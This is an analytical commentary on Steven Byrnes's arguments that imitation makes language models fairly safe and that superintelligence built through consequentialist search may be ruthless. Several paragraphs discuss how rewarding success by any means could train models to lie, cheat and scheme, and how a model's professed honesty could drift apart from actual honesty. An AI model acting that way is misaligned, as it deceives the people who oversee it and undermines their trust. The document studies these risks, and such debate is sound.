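Byrnes (2025) also thinks, in *Foom & Doom 2*, that imitation made language models fairly safe. Prediction training turns whatever is in a model's training data directly into behaviour, but people don't learn this way. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what queueing leads to, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. A pretrained model can reproduce kind behaviour without wanting anything, so its kindness usually isn't part of a hidden plan.

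Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's image of an actress is misleading because an actress expects her character to do something and then separately decides whether to do it. A pretrained model makes no separate decision, since its prediction is also its output. This seems right about how the model produces text, but the model could still use either kind of search to arrive at its prediction.

Byrnes supports the claim that current models get about 99% of their competence from imitation with a made-up example about a hard mathematical proof. In the example, a randomly initialized network would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on verifiable rewards to 30%. By those figures, pretraining accounts for about 156 of 164 bits of improvement, or 95%.

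But counting bits is a poor way to measure where planning ability comes from. Much of the gain from pretraining is the ability to produce readable text about mathematics, and a much better search could still account for the last few bits. Byrnes acknowledges that his rule of thumb may stop holding as developers use more reward training. He argues that rewarding success by any means favours lying and cheating, so concern about scheming should rise.

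Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, extends this argument to superintelligence. He thinks an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating humans or through what he calls consequentialism, which means searching for actions that achieve its goals. If language models keep relying on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond human data, and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI. If developers do get them past human data, it will be through consequentialism. He concludes that the resulting AI will be ruthless in either case, unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

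One commenter objected that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans should be able to make similar inventions. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least when the subject is missing from its data. He imagines millions of models spending the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. To build whole new sciences there, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He argues that this choice has to depend on results and would gradually dilute what they had learned from people.

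The proofs of open conjectures in autumn 2026 count against the idea that language models can't go beyond human results, although proving a conjecture is a smaller achievement than founding a science. Because developers also trained those systems with rewards, the proofs fit the branch of Byrnes's argument in which language models come to rely on consequentialism.

The weakest step is from consequentialism to ruthlessness. Most humans pursue goals without being ruthless, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Some commenters suggested that imitation could give a model a human-like character, which developers could maintain by repeating character training as the model learns. Byrnes answered that such training works because the model is still close to human text. In that text, people who say they will be honest usually are, but in a model that has drifted far from it, saying so and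 being honest may no longer go together. His argument doesn't establish how far a model can drift before this happens, which is an empirical question.
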